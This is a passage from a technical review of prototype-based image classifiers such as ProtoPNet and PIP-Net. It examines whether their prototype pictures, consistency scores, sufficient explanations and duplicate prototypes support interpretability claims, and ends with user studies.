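With the best encoder, car prototypes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, or about 87 fewer of the 5,794 test photographs classified correctly. They worked as well as prototypes from unseen birds. Only the smallest encoder lost much accuracy.

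This result is possible because 2,000 similarity scores contain a great deal of information about where a bird's patches lie in latent space, and the last layer can learn to identify the species from that information. It works much as a walker on flat ground can work out their position from the distances to three landmarks, not all in a line, whatever the landmarks are. Refitting the last layer matters, because when Baniecki and Biecek left it unchanged, accuracy fell as they replaced more of the prototypes.

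The network computes with the vector, and the picture is a label that people attach to it. A wrong label doesn't affect the computation, so high accuracy is no evidence that the pictures describe what the network compares. A picture also may not show what its prototype helps to identify. In one correct classification of a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important match was between the bird's eye and a prototype whose picture was a car's headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4.

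The experiment does not show that the original bird pictures were misleading. Some of the car patches suggest what a prototype responds to. One prototype that matches orange parts of birds also matches orange parts of cars, so a patch can score highly without feathers or the shape of a bird. Another matches black wings and black car doors. Other pairs, such as a bird's belly and a headlight, are harder to interpret. Baniecki and Biecek warn against reading too much into any of these pairs, because people who expect a resemblance tend to find one. They make the same objection to ordinary prototypes, where a resemblance between two birds is even easier to find.

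The paper also reports that people who control a prototype network's training can make its explanations conceal the real reason for a prediction.

### The rule that prototypes come from their own class

A defender of ProtoPNet can reply that its projection would never select an image of a car, because Chen and colleagues allow each prototype to take only a training patch from its own class. ProtoViT normally follows the same rule. Baniecki and Biecek broke the rule to get their main result, so they tested a network that nobody would build in good faith.

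They also tried a version that follows the rule literally. They gave the car pictures random species labels, so that a prototype for the least auklet could choose only from the cars labelled "least auklet". The accuracy was 68.6 per cent with DeiT-Tiny, 77.1 with DeiT-Small and 74.5 with CaiT-XXS-24, which is 9 to 16 points lower than with bird prototypes. Much of the success in the main experiment therefore depended on being able to search all the cars for the best match. But all three accuracies were still far above the half a per cent expected from guessing among 200 species.

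The reply is correct about where prototypes come from. Anyone with the training photographs can also check that the rule was followed, by encoding the photographs of a species and looking for a patch that equals the prototype. This check would expose the cars. It would also expose the unseen birds, which a reader could easily mistake for genuine prototypes.

The rule does not determine what a prototype responds to. Encoders A and B in the red wing example both satisfy it, yet their prototypes mean different things. A patch from an image of the right species can also show a branch or a piece of sky. And a picture of the right species looks convincing whether or not the network's comparison makes sense, whereas a reader who saw a headlight would suspect a problem.

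Some designs, such as ProtoPool, deliberately let several species share a prototype. This reduces the number of prototypes but can produce odd explanations. *This Looks Like Those* describes a case in which ProtoPool matched the head of a brown thrasher, a brown bird with a streaked belly, to the blue head of a barn swallow. The two heads may well share a feature that the network uses, but nobody can tell from a single patch what it is.

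### Following a prototype from photograph to photograph

If the training patch can't fix a prototype's meaning, we can find that meaning by looking at what the prototype matches in many photographs. In the bird photographs, the birds' parts are marked, so purity, a measure from the PIP-Net paper, can be used to check whether a prototype's ten best matches show the same part.

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, proposed a consistency score that uses all the test photographs of the prototype's species. In each one, they draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the highest point of the enlarged activation map and record which parts lie inside. Let $a_{ij}$ be the share of these photographs in which the box of prototype $j$ contains part $i$. The consistency score of a network with $m$ prototypes is

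$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_i a_{ij} \ge 0.8\right],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and as 0 otherwise. Suppose a species has 30 test photographs, and a prototype's box contains the eye in 27 of them and the beak in 22. The largest share is 0.9, so the prototype counts as consistent. If the box contained the eye in only 23 photographs, the prototype would fail.

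Their stability score is the share of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts before and after they add random noise, averaged over the prototypes. The table gives the lowest and highest values over five encoders, in per cent. The last row is for a network that Huang and colleagues designed to improve both scores.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
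| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

More than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes fail the consistency test with every encoder. This is a serious result because the test is fairly lenient. The box covers a tenth of the photograph, and the eye, beak and forehead are so close together that a prototype can match different parts of the head and still pass. For the prototypes that fail, a caption such as "head of a clay-coloured sparrow" would be wrong in many photographs, even if the training patch clearly shows a head.

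ProtoTree's scores probably make it look worse than it is. The boxes come from enlarged activation maps, which Xu-Darme and colleagues found to be especially inaccurate for ProtoTree, so a prototype that matches the right part can fail because its box is in the wrong place.

The stability score can be too strict or too lenient. A small shift of the box counts as a failure if a single part drops out of it. But a prototype that always matches the sky is perfectly stable, because its box contains no parts before or after noise is added. Its consistency would be zero, so the two scores need to be read together.

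Consistency, like purity, shows only that a prototype keeps matching the same place on the bird, not what the network compares there. The calculation also does not use the prototype's own picture, so a prototype pictured as a car's headlight would pass if it always matched the eye of one species. The matched photographs are the right place to assess a prototype's meaning, as the score does, but a high score does not guarantee that the picture shown to readers expresses that meaning.

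### Why some prototypes wander

Huang and colleagues suggest one cause. Suppose a prototype for the chipping sparrow matches its wing. The field sparrow has almost the same wing, and training penalises the prototype for matching it. The prototype then has to match the wing of one species but not the nearly identical wing of the other. A concept such as "striped wing" would apply to both, so a prototype that meets both requirements may end up responding to something else.

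Their remedy lets each prototype count only towards its own class. With ResNet-34, this raised consistency from 52.9 to 67.5 per cent. Their explanation for the gain is incomplete. ProtoPNet's initial negative weights for other classes have the same effect as larger weights for a prototype's own class, and even without negative weights, softmax lowers the probability of the right species when a wrong species' prototypes match. The remedy may help as much by keeping every prototype's weight for its own class positive, which ProtoPNet does not guarantee when its last layer is refitted.

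A further change addresses the loss of spatial information in deep layers. It measures how similar the encodings of each pair of grid positions are in an early layer and in the last one, and penalises large differences between the two similarities. This added 3.1 points of consistency. The largest improvement came before either change. Huang and colleagues replaced ProtoPNet's similarity formula with an inner product, added a penalty that makes the prototypes of a class differ, and chose new training settings. With ResNet-34, these together raised consistency from 15.1 to 52.9 per cent.

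They also found that species with a larger share of consistent prototypes were easier for ProtoPNet to classify, and that consistency rose during training. They conclude that interpretability and accuracy go together. However, a better encoder is likely to improve both, which could be a simpler explanation for the correlation. The car experiment fits either explanation, because replacing the pictures doesn't necessarily change where the prototypes match.

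### A wider evaluation

In 2025, Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net by 22 measures, one group of which resembles the stability score. For these, they slightly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each picture, added noise, a little blur and light JPEG compression, and followed the five highest-scoring prototypes. The table shows how far the best match moved, in steps on a 7 by 7 grid, and the percentage change in the similarity score. The last two columns are for photographs of ten kinds of animal, which are easier to tell apart than bird species or car models.

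| Network | Birds, steps | Birds, score (%) | Cars, steps | Cars, score (%) | Animals, steps | Animals, score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.20 | 16.9 | 0.79 | 20.6 | 1.83 | 58.6 |
| ProtoPool | 2.64 | 49.3 | 1.22 | 34.9 | 1.43 | 51.7 |
| PIP-Net | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

A step on this grid is 32 pixels, enough to go from a bird's head to its breast. After changes that a person would hardly notice, ProtoPNet's best match moved by more than one step on average, while PIP-Net's matches almost never moved. PIP-Net is explicitly trained to assign two altered views of a patch to the same prototype, so its training resembled this test. The percentages also favour PIP-Net somewhat, because its scores cannot exceed 1 and a score close to that limit has little room to change. The difference in movement is more convincing because all three networks used the same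 grid.

ProtoPNet was least stable on the easiest task. Schlinge and colleagues think that it relies on simple features such as colour when these are enough to separate the classes, because nothing in its training favours better features. A prototype can therefore represent less than its picture shows when the classes are easy to tell apart.

PIP-Net also had the highest consistency in this evaluation, but Schlinge and colleagues describe consistency as low for all the networks and conclude that prototypes generally do not correspond to individual parts. Their version of the score is difficult to interpret because even good prototypes would be expected to score low. It averages the shares for all the parts instead of taking the largest share. If the average covers all 15 parts, a prototype that matched the beak and no other part in every photograph would score only 1/15, or about 7 per cent,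 while a box around the entire bird could score 100 per cent.

They attribute PIP-Net's better result on purity to the fact that purity considers only the ten best matches, whereas their score includes every test photograph in which the prototype is among the five strongest. They infer that PIP-Net's prototypes match one part consistently when the similarity score is close to perfect, but match other parts when it is lower. A reader who wants to know what a prototype means should therefore see ordinary matches as well as the best ones. The evaluation also reduced PIP-Net's grid from 28 by 28 positions to 7 by 7, which may have contributed to the drop.

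They also tried to teach the networks visible attributes directly, with 49 labels, such as stripes, for pictures of 50 kinds of animal. PIP-Net reached 62.4 per cent accuracy, ProtoPool 46.3 and ProtoPNet 43.9. Schlinge and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks struggle to extract understandable features. Higher accuracy would not have shown that the networks can extract them, because the labels are assigned by kind of animal. Every picture of a zebra counts as striped, so a network can get "stripes" right by recognising a zebra's head.

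### Several patches for one prototype

An obvious remedy for the ambiguity of one patch is to show more patches. Any network can display the nearest matches to a prototype, but these have different scores, and a reader can't tell which differences between them the network ignores. *ProtoConcepts*, the method in *This Looks Like Those*, makes this explicit by turning each prototype from a point into a ball in latent space. All patches inside the ball get exactly the same score. If $d^2$ is the squared distance from a patch to the centre of the ball and $r$ sets the ball's size, the score is

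$$\min\left(\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},\ \log\frac{r+1}{r+\varepsilon}\right).$$

Patches at squared distances of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.1 all score 2.40 when $r$ is 0.1. In ProtoPNet, they would score 6.81, 3.04 and 2.40.

During training, ProtoConcepts draws the patches of a photograph towards several prototypes of its class instead of only the nearest, so that more balls contain training patches. A penalty on the radius keeps the balls small. ProtoConcepts omits the projection step and, after training, removes any prototype whose ball contains no training patches. It displays each remaining prototype using the training patches inside its ball.

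Each extra patch can rule out an interpretation. If a ball contains a red wing and a red foot, the prototype can't require a wing or feathers, but if it contains only red wings, the reader still can't tell whether the colour or the wing matters. This limits the method when prototypes belong to a single species, because birds of one species tend to have the same colours, shapes and textures in the same places. Prototypes shared between species should be more informative. One shared prototype in the paper contains the slender beaks and black heads of orchard orioles and eastern towhees, which otherwise look quite different.

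In another of the paper's examples, several patches suggest a different meaning than one patch does. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet shows a patch with a red throat, the feature that distinguishes males from females. The matching prototype in the version with balls contains some patches with red throats and some with grey throats. These patches seem to share a grey head and its transition to a white breast. The two networks were trained separately, so the second can't establish what the first one's prototype meant, but the comparison shows how easily "red throat" could be the wrong reading.

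The change had little effect on accuracy. On bird images, ProtoPNet scored 77.9 per cent with balls and 78.0 without them when the encoder was VGG-19, and 80.7 and 80.1 with DenseNet-161. However, balls that start too small can end up empty. In a version of ProtoPool with 202 prototypes, a starting radius of 4.0 left only 61 balls with any patches in them, and accuracy fell from 85.4 to 81.5 per cent when the empty ones were removed. A starting radius of 5.0 filled all 202 with almost no loss of accuracy, but larger balls can also contain patches with little in common.

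For each of ten photographs, online workers saw prototypes for the two most probable species and had to say which species the network had chosen. They were right 62.1 per cent of the time with several patches per prototype and 51.5 per cent with ProtoPNet's single patches, where guessing would give 50. The gain is statistically clear but modest, and the workers did not have to say what a prototype stood for. The designers acknowledge that people still have to work out what the patches have in common.

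### Names that people can check against pictures

Concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on named concepts, have the opposite problem. They provide the name but no picture of what the network counts as an example. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, combine the two. Their network classifies a picture in four steps:

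1. A segmentation program cuts out parts of the picture and blacks out everything else.
2. The encoder compares each part with all the prototypes and gives each prototype a probability.
3. Each prototype has a list of named concepts. The part takes over the concepts of the prototypes it resembles, and the network rounds each one to yes or no.
4. The last layer predicts the class from these answers.

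The rounding prevents leakage through small differences between concept values. The main product for a reader is a table that shows each prototype as a picture beside its concepts. One row for face photographs pairs a picture with "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". The reader can also look up a concept and see all its prototypes. The prototypes for "brown hair" have different hairstyles, which suggests that the style doesn't matter.

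The design also ties each vector more closely to its picture. A decoder draws the prototype, and the encoder encodes the drawing. The network uses only this encoding, so the vector can't contain anything that is missing from the picture. Halfway through training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest real part from the training data to keep the pictures realistic. Someone could still insert a car as a prototype, but it would appear in the table next to "red beak", where anyone could see the mistake.

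To test whether such corrections help, Colamonaco and colleagues trained the network on pictures of digits with some deliberately wrong concept labels, so that some prototypes showed one digit but had the name of another. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures from 92.9 to 96.9 per cent, and correcting their names raised it from 92.8 to 97.8. An ordinary bottleneck model has no comparable way to find and repair the error. Digits are an easy case, though, because everyone can see that a 2 is not a 5. Checking the names of features in a medical scan would require an expert.

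The network can still misidentify a concept after a person has checked the table. Suppose it uses the red wing example's encoder A, which barely encodes whether a part is a wing. The table correctly pairs the picture of a red wing with "red" and "wing", and a person approves the row. When the network is then given a picture of a red foot, it matches the foot to this prototype and classifies it as a wing. Colamonaco and colleagues define a concept as present if a part "looks like" one of its prototypes, but the encoder determines which parts count as alike, so the definition depends on premise 3.

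Training discourages this error by penalising wrong concepts and matches between a part and a prototype whose picture differs from it pixel by pixel. Guessing would get 50 per cent of the concepts right. The trained model got 90.0 per cent right for birds, compared with 89.9 for an ordinary bottleneck model, and 78.5 per cent for faces, compared with 81.3. Many inherited names are therefore wrong for the picture being classified, even when they are right for the prototype.

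We can learn little about parts from the results for birds, because Colamonaco and colleagues treated each whole photograph as a single part. A prototype is then a complete bird with a long list of features, and the picture doesn't show which region made the network choose it. The network named the right species in 63.4 per cent of photographs, about the same as the ordinary bottleneck model (63.6) and a plain network (64.5) in the same experiment, but far below the 80 per cent or more that many prototype networks reach. On computer-drawn objects, accuracy rose with the number of prototypes, but someone has to check another row for each prototype added.

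## How many distinct prototypes a decision rests on

ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, so it computes 2,000 similarity scores for every photograph, and all of them can affect the prediction. An explanation usually shows ten or fewer of these scores. Premise 5, that the prototypes are few enough and different enough for a person to follow the decision, depends on whether the scores shown are enough to determine the prediction and whether they are separate reasons for it.

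### When the displayed scores are enough

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) defines an abductive latent explanation as a list of scores that is sufficient to explain a prediction. A list is sufficient if every latent encoding consistent with it leads to the same prediction.

Their example is a network with five prototypes that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. For one photograph, it computes these scores:

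| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The totals are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. A display of only the highest score would show the royal's beak and look convincing, but the reader would learn only that the other four scores are no higher than 8. The display would have been the same if the two emperor prototypes had scored 6 and 7, yet the network would have chosen emperor by 137 to 115.

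Adding the second-highest score, 3 for the emperor's neck patch, settles the decision. The three scores still hidden must now be between 0 and 3. In the worst case for royal, the emperor's beak and the black back both score 3 and the royal's crest scores 0, but royal still wins by 95 to 81. The score that completes the explanation is evidence for the wrong species, but it helps because it limits how high the lower-ranked scores can be.

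The same test works for any number of classes. Let $a_j$ be the score of prototype $j$, $w_{cj}$ its weight for the predicted class $c$, and $w_{kj}$ its weight for another class $k$. The list is sufficient if

$$\sum_j (w_{cj} - w_{kj})\,a_j \ge 0$$

for every other class $k$ and for all values of the hidden scores between 0 and the lowest score on the list. A program adds scores in descending order until this holds.

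If each prototype had a weight of exactly 1 for its own species and 0 for the others, and the ten highest scores all belonged to the predicted species, those ten would always be enough to determine the prediction. Any other species' ten scores would all be lower and could not add up to a higher total. A longer list is necessary when prototypes of other species rank among the highest, or when the weights are unequal.

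### Hundreds of scores for one bird

Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven image datasets and computed the lists. For birds, a sufficient list contained 239 scores on average, 217 when the prediction was right and 352 when it was wrong. For cars, the average was 12 for right predictions and 141 for wrong ones. For handwritten digits, the list had about nine scores. Wrong predictions probably need longer lists because the second-ranked class tends to score almost as high as the predicted one. Soria and colleagues suggest treating a long list as a warning that the prediction may be wrong.

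They conclude that nearly all the explanations ProtoPNet normally gives are misleading, in the sense that the same display could accompany a different prediction. The averages make this very plausible for birds, but they do not establish it for cars, because many car photographs could need ten scores or fewer even though the average is 12.

The guarantee may also be stricter than a reader needs, because it covers every combination of scores within the limits, including combinations that no photograph would produce. A list that fails the test could still determine the answer for every photograph of a real bird.

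Geometry rules out some of the impossible combinations of distances. If a latent patch is 1 away from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 away from another, the triangle inequality puts the patch between 4 and 6 away from the second. Two known distances restrict the patch further. When two prototypes are 5 apart and a patch is 3 from one and 4 from the other, the patch lies somewhere in a ball of radius 2.4, which limits its distance to every other prototype. Each entry in a list of this kind pairs one patch with one prototype, and a bird photograph has 98,000 such pairs. With the triangle inequality, correctly classified birds needed 671 pairs on average, while misclassified ones needed all 98,000.

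Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the method in August 2026 to networks that measure similarity in other ways. TesNet compares directions instead of distances, and the Gaussian version of ProtoPNet gives each prototype its own width. These are the average numbers of scores when the program adds them in descending order:

| Network | Birds | Flowers | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
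| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 95 | 257 | 63 |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 | about 16 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | – | – |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 |

No network has the shortest lists on all three collections. PIP-Net needs only 18 scores for a bird but more than ProtoPNet for a cat or dog. Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's short lists to its last layer, where most weights are zero and none are negative. When they started instead from the prototypes with a positive weight for the predicted class, PIP-Net's lists shrank to 103 scores for flowers and 30 for cats and dogs.

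The lengths of the lists also vary widely between photographs. PIP-Net's average of 18 has a standard deviation of 38, so a minority of birds must need very long lists while most need fewer than 18 scores. The geometric lists are slow to compute. With ProtoPNet, the method based on balls took about 41 minutes per bird on average, compared with one second for the descending list, and it ran out of time for TesNet and the Gaussian network.

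### Ten prototypes, one wing

A list of 314 scores may contain fewer than 314 different reasons for a decision. If two prototypes of a species are identical and each has a weight of 1, they always have the same score, and together they contribute the same amount as one prototype with a weight of 2. The display still shows two matches, which a reader will naturally count as two pieces of evidence.

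Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, show a ProtoPNet in which six of a species' ten prototypes respond to nearly the same wing pattern. For another species, the American goldfinch, five of the ten lie on the background. To measure this, they compare the highlighted regions with the marked parts of the bird and compute

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{redundancy} + \text{imbalance}).$$

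Redundancy is the overlap between the regions of prototypes that match the same part. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, of the number of prototypes per part. A second score, coverage, is high when most prototypes match some part and most parts have a prototype.

| Network | Diversity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 |
| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 |
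| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 |
| Lin and Wright's network | 0.277 | 0.589 |
| The same, with a penalty for background | 0.427 | 0.596 |

The two scores are best read together because a prototype that matches only background is not assigned to any part, so ten copies of it would not increase the measured redundancy. This may explain why PixPNet has both the highest diversity and the lowest coverage. Lin and Wright's network processes the encoder's output in ten parallel streams and compares each of a species' ten prototypes with a different stream. This separation accounts for less than half of the improvement over ProtoPNet, and the penalty for background accounts for the rest.

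Nothing in ProtoPNet's training directly discourages duplicates. One good match per photograph satisfies the cluster cost, and if the wing is the best clue to a species, a second wing prototype can reduce the classification error more than a mediocre leg prototype. Projection can then turn near-duplicates into exact duplicates, because two prototypes that lie close together may have the same nearest training patch. Elhadri and colleagues also attribute duplicates to the fixed number of prototypes per class. Some parts distinguish groups of species rather than single species, so they are inevitably repeated when each species has its own ten prototypes.

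### The argument from neural collapse

Jia and colleagues argued in March 2026 that duplication is unavoidable unless the design forbids it. They derive this from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of ordinary classifiers. Their argument has three steps:

1. When training continues after the network has learned to classify its training examples, the variation within each class shrinks towards zero.
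2. The latent patches of a class therefore converge on a single point, the class mean.
3. All the prototypes of the class converge on that point too, because that is where they match best.

At the end, ten prototypes contain no more information than one.

There is good evidence for the first step when it is applied to whole images. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that the variation within classes falls as training proceeds, while the class means spread out until every pair forms the same angle. These measurements use the activations that enter the last layer, which are one list of numbers per image. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) defines the effect for the same kind of list.

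The second step does not follow from this, because many classifiers average the latent patches of an image before the last layer, and the averages can be the same across images even when the patches within each image differ. Suppose every photograph of a species has a head patch at (2, 0) and a wing patch at (0, 2). The average is (1, 1) for every photograph, so the averages don't vary between images, but the head and wing patches are still far apart. ProtoPNet instead takes the highest score for each prototype, so all photographs of a species can get the same scores if each has one patch at the head prototype and one at the wing prototype, whatever the other 47 patches contain.

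The second step holds in full only if even a patch of sky encodes the species. The hypothetical encoder that puts this information in all 49 patches would meet that condition, but it is an additional assumption that real encoders do.

*Feature Collapse* (2023) describes a different kind of convergence, in which patches that play the same role in a task, such as two patches of grass, receive the same encoding. If this happened in a bird classifier, heads would share one encoding and wings another, so prototypes could still differ. They would be duplicates only if several of them represented the same role.

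The third step is more secure. Projection can only set a prototype to the encoding of one of the species' patches, so if those encodings were all almost the same, the ten prototypes would be too.

As evidence, Jia and colleagues offer results from AMP, their network with perpendicular prototypes. Without the right-angle constraint, its consistency on birds fell from 76.8 to 65.0 per cent. They also asked 50 people to rate explanations, and AMP received better ratings than ProtoPNet and TesNet for showing distinct parts. These results suggest that the constraint is useful, but they do not establish what causes duplicate prototypes, because the experiments do not measure how much the patches of a class vary or how similar its prototypes become during training. The usual measure of neural collapse compares variation within classes with variation between them, and researchers could apply it directly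 to latent patches.

### Duplicates without classes

Prototypes also duplicate one another in networks trained without labels. Such a network learns to assign different views of a photograph to the same prototypes. In *Why Prototypes Collapse*, Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025) counted the distinct prototypes in several published networks, treating two as duplicates if the angle between them was less than about 13 degrees. One network, DINO, started with 60,000 prototypes and ended with 908 distinct ones.

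Arteaga and colleagues trace the duplicate prototypes to training the encoder and the prototypes together on the same loss. Early in training, moving the prototypes close together can reduce the loss without improving the encoder. When they fitted the prototypes separately, as centres of clusters in the encoder's output, the duplicates disappeared. ProtoPNet also trains its encoder and prototypes together in its first stage, so joint training could also cause duplicates there, though its loss is different. On this account, duplication starts early in training, whereas neural collapse happens at the end.

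They also found that in DINOv2, a later network with separate sets of prototypes for whole images and for patches, 98 per cent of the image prototypes were redundant but only 15.9 per cent of the patch prototypes were. This counts against treating the two levels as the same, though the comparison is indirect because DINOv2's patches come from every kind of photograph and not from one species of bird.

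### Merging, sharing and trees

Designers have tried to reduce duplication in several ways, some of which also reduce the number of prototypes:

| Design | Mechanism | Prototypes for 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | Merges similar prototypes after training | Fewer than 2,000 |
| ProtoPool | All species draw on a common pool | About 200 |
| ProtoTree | Each prototype is a test in a decision tree | About 200 |
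| ProtoQuant | Clusters of patches, shared by all species | Set in advance, from 500 to 128,000 |
| AMP | Prototypes of a species are perpendicular | Up to ten per species, usually three in use |
| OPAL | Fixed perpendicular prototypes that compete for positions | Five per species |

*ProtoPShare* (2020) merges prototypes instead of pruning them as ProtoPNet does. An inspection of the pruned prototypes found that about 30 per cent showed significant parts of the object, not background. ProtoPShare merges prototypes that respond similarly to the data, even if their vectors are not close together, which can reveal that two species share a feature. Lin and Wright found that its diversity was only 0.03 higher than ProtoPNet's.

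ProtoPool, introduced by Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, learns during training which prototypes from a shared pool to use for each species. Each species' assignment is spread over many prototypes at first and gradually narrows. ProtoPool also changes the score to keep prototypes off the background, as *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) explains. It subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the image from its highest similarity. A prototype with a similarity of 5 at one position and 0 at the other 48 gets a score of 4.9, while one with a similarity of 5 everywhere gets 0.

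Sufficient lists don't shrink in proportion to the pool of prototypes. For birds, ProtoPool's lists are less than a quarter as long as ProtoPNet's, but they contain 30 per cent of ProtoPool's prototypes, compared with about 16 per cent for ProtoPNet.

ProtoTree, the design in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), replaces the weighted sum with a sequence of tests. At each branching point, the network takes one of two branches depending on whether a prototype is present in the photograph. A tree with one end point for each of 200 species has 199 branching points, which fits the reported tenfold reduction in prototypes. If the tree is balanced, a photograph reaches a species after about eight tests.

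When the network follows a single path, the outcomes of those eight tests are a sufficient explanation, because no other prototype can change the result. None of the designs based on sums has such a short sufficient explanation for birds. However, some of the tests will show that a prototype is absent, and Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid this reasoning by elimination. The tree also does not guarantee what its prototypes represent. In a comparison by Janusz and colleagues, ProtoTree's purity was 0.14, the lowest of the designs they list.

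### A codebook of patches

ProtoQuant, designed by Janusz and colleagues, fits its prototypes before it uses the species labels, while the encoder stays fixed. Arteaga and colleagues removed duplicates with a similar separation. The prototypes form a codebook, a fixed set of vectors, and each latent patch is represented by the entry most similar to it. The entries start perpendicular or nearly so, but nothing keeps them that way. They are not tied to particular species, so one entry can serve several. For a photograph of a daisy, the training patches nearest to a single entry came from several classes.

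Using a ConvNeXt-Tiny encoder, Janusz and colleagues found that accuracy on birds was about the same with a codebook of 4,000 entries as with one of 128,000, so most entries in the largest codebook add little or nothing to the classification. The researchers suspect that the extra entries capture peculiarities of individual photographs. The purity of ProtoQuant's prototypes was 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's 0.46.

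A decision can also rest on many prototypes when the codebook is shared. Accuracy fell sharply when each species was limited to ten entries, which suggests that, before further training, the evidence for a species was spread over many entries that each contributed a little.

### Perpendicular prototypes

AMP rules out exact duplicates within a species. Its prototypes have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the squared distance between any two is 2. AMP also learns how many prototypes a species needs. Each prototype has a non-negative weight, and every training step subtracts a small fixed amount from it. If the prototype doesn't reduce the classification error enough to offset this, its weight falls to zero and the prototype drops out of the sum. Training started with ten prototypes, and most bird photographs ended up with three active ones and most cars with four.

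Orthogonality alone does not make the prototypes meaningful or fix how many of them contribute. Suppose a latent patch is at (3, 4) and two prototypes with equal weights are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). With AMP's squared inner product, the prototypes contribute 9 and 16. If we rotate the pair to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), they contribute 25 and 0. The total for this patch is still 25, but it now comes from one prototype instead of two. Jia and colleagues therefore add two penalties, one for activation maps that are spread out and one for maps that overlap.

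OPAL shows that perpendicular prototypes can still all respond to the same place. Carretero and colleagues measured how often the five prototypes of a species have their highest activation at the same position. Their score is 0 per cent if all five positions differ and 100 per cent if they coincide. If the five prototypes use only two positions, it is 75 per cent. They tested OPAL with and without its competition rule, under which the activations of all prototypes at a position must add up to 1:

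| Pictures | Perpendicular only (%) | With competition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 77.3 | 1.7 |
| Cars | 78.7 | 1.4 |
| Cats and dogs | 93.2 | 1.0 |
| Dog breeds | 93.6 | 4.9 |
| Flowers | 72.1 | 0.1 |

Almost all of the spatial variety comes from the competition. The middle column may overstate the duplication, because two prototypes at the same position could respond to different features, such as colour and shape. The last column may understate it, because two neighbouring positions on the same wing count as different.

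OPAL also gives a species a higher similarity score when a photograph activates all five of its prototypes. With the same overall strength of evidence, activating only one lowers the score by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2. This encourages the network to find five places even if the bird has fewer than five distinctive parts. When Carretero and colleagues raised the number of prototypes per species to ten, a few responded to uninformative regions or background.

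AMP and OPAL cannot easily set their prototypes equal to training patches, because real patches are seldom perpendicular. In ProtoPNet, for example, every number in a latent patch is between 0 and 1, so two patches are perpendicular only if no entry is above zero in both. This is unlikely for a head and a wing from the same encoder. Projecting the prototypes onto training patches would therefore destroy the right angles that AMP maintains during training.

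In OPAL, a patch can come close to a prototype but never match it exactly. Each prototype is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so a patch could equal it only if that prototype took the whole activation at that position. Softmax gives every prototype a share above zero, so this cannot happen, and premise 2 is false for every prototype in the network.

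## What people can do with prototype explanations

A person might use the prototypes shown beside a photograph to decide whether to believe the network's prediction, to find and fix a fault in the network, or to make a better judgement of their own. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with another. For example, it can make it obvious which species the network chose without helping the person notice that the choice is wrong.

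### Spotting a wrong prediction

In *HIVE*, Sunnie Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They tested two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and two kinds of heat map, from Grad-CAM and BagNet. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method that marks the regions behind an ordinary network's prediction. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions and displays it as a map.

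In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four species and picked the species they thought was correct. The researchers hid the species' names so that nobody could answer from knowledge of birds. These are the results, in per cent:

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct species picked out of four |
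|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |

The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly, and guessing would give 25 per cent.

People found ProtoPNet's explanations convincing more often when the prediction was right. The gap of 19.6 points is the largest of the four, but it is still too small to be of much use. If a network is right about 80 per cent of the time and people accept its predictions at these rates, the predictions they accept are right about 85 per cent of the time. The predictions they reject are still right about 70 per cent of the time, so someone who overruled the network whenever its explanation looked unconvincing would mostly be rejecting correct answers.

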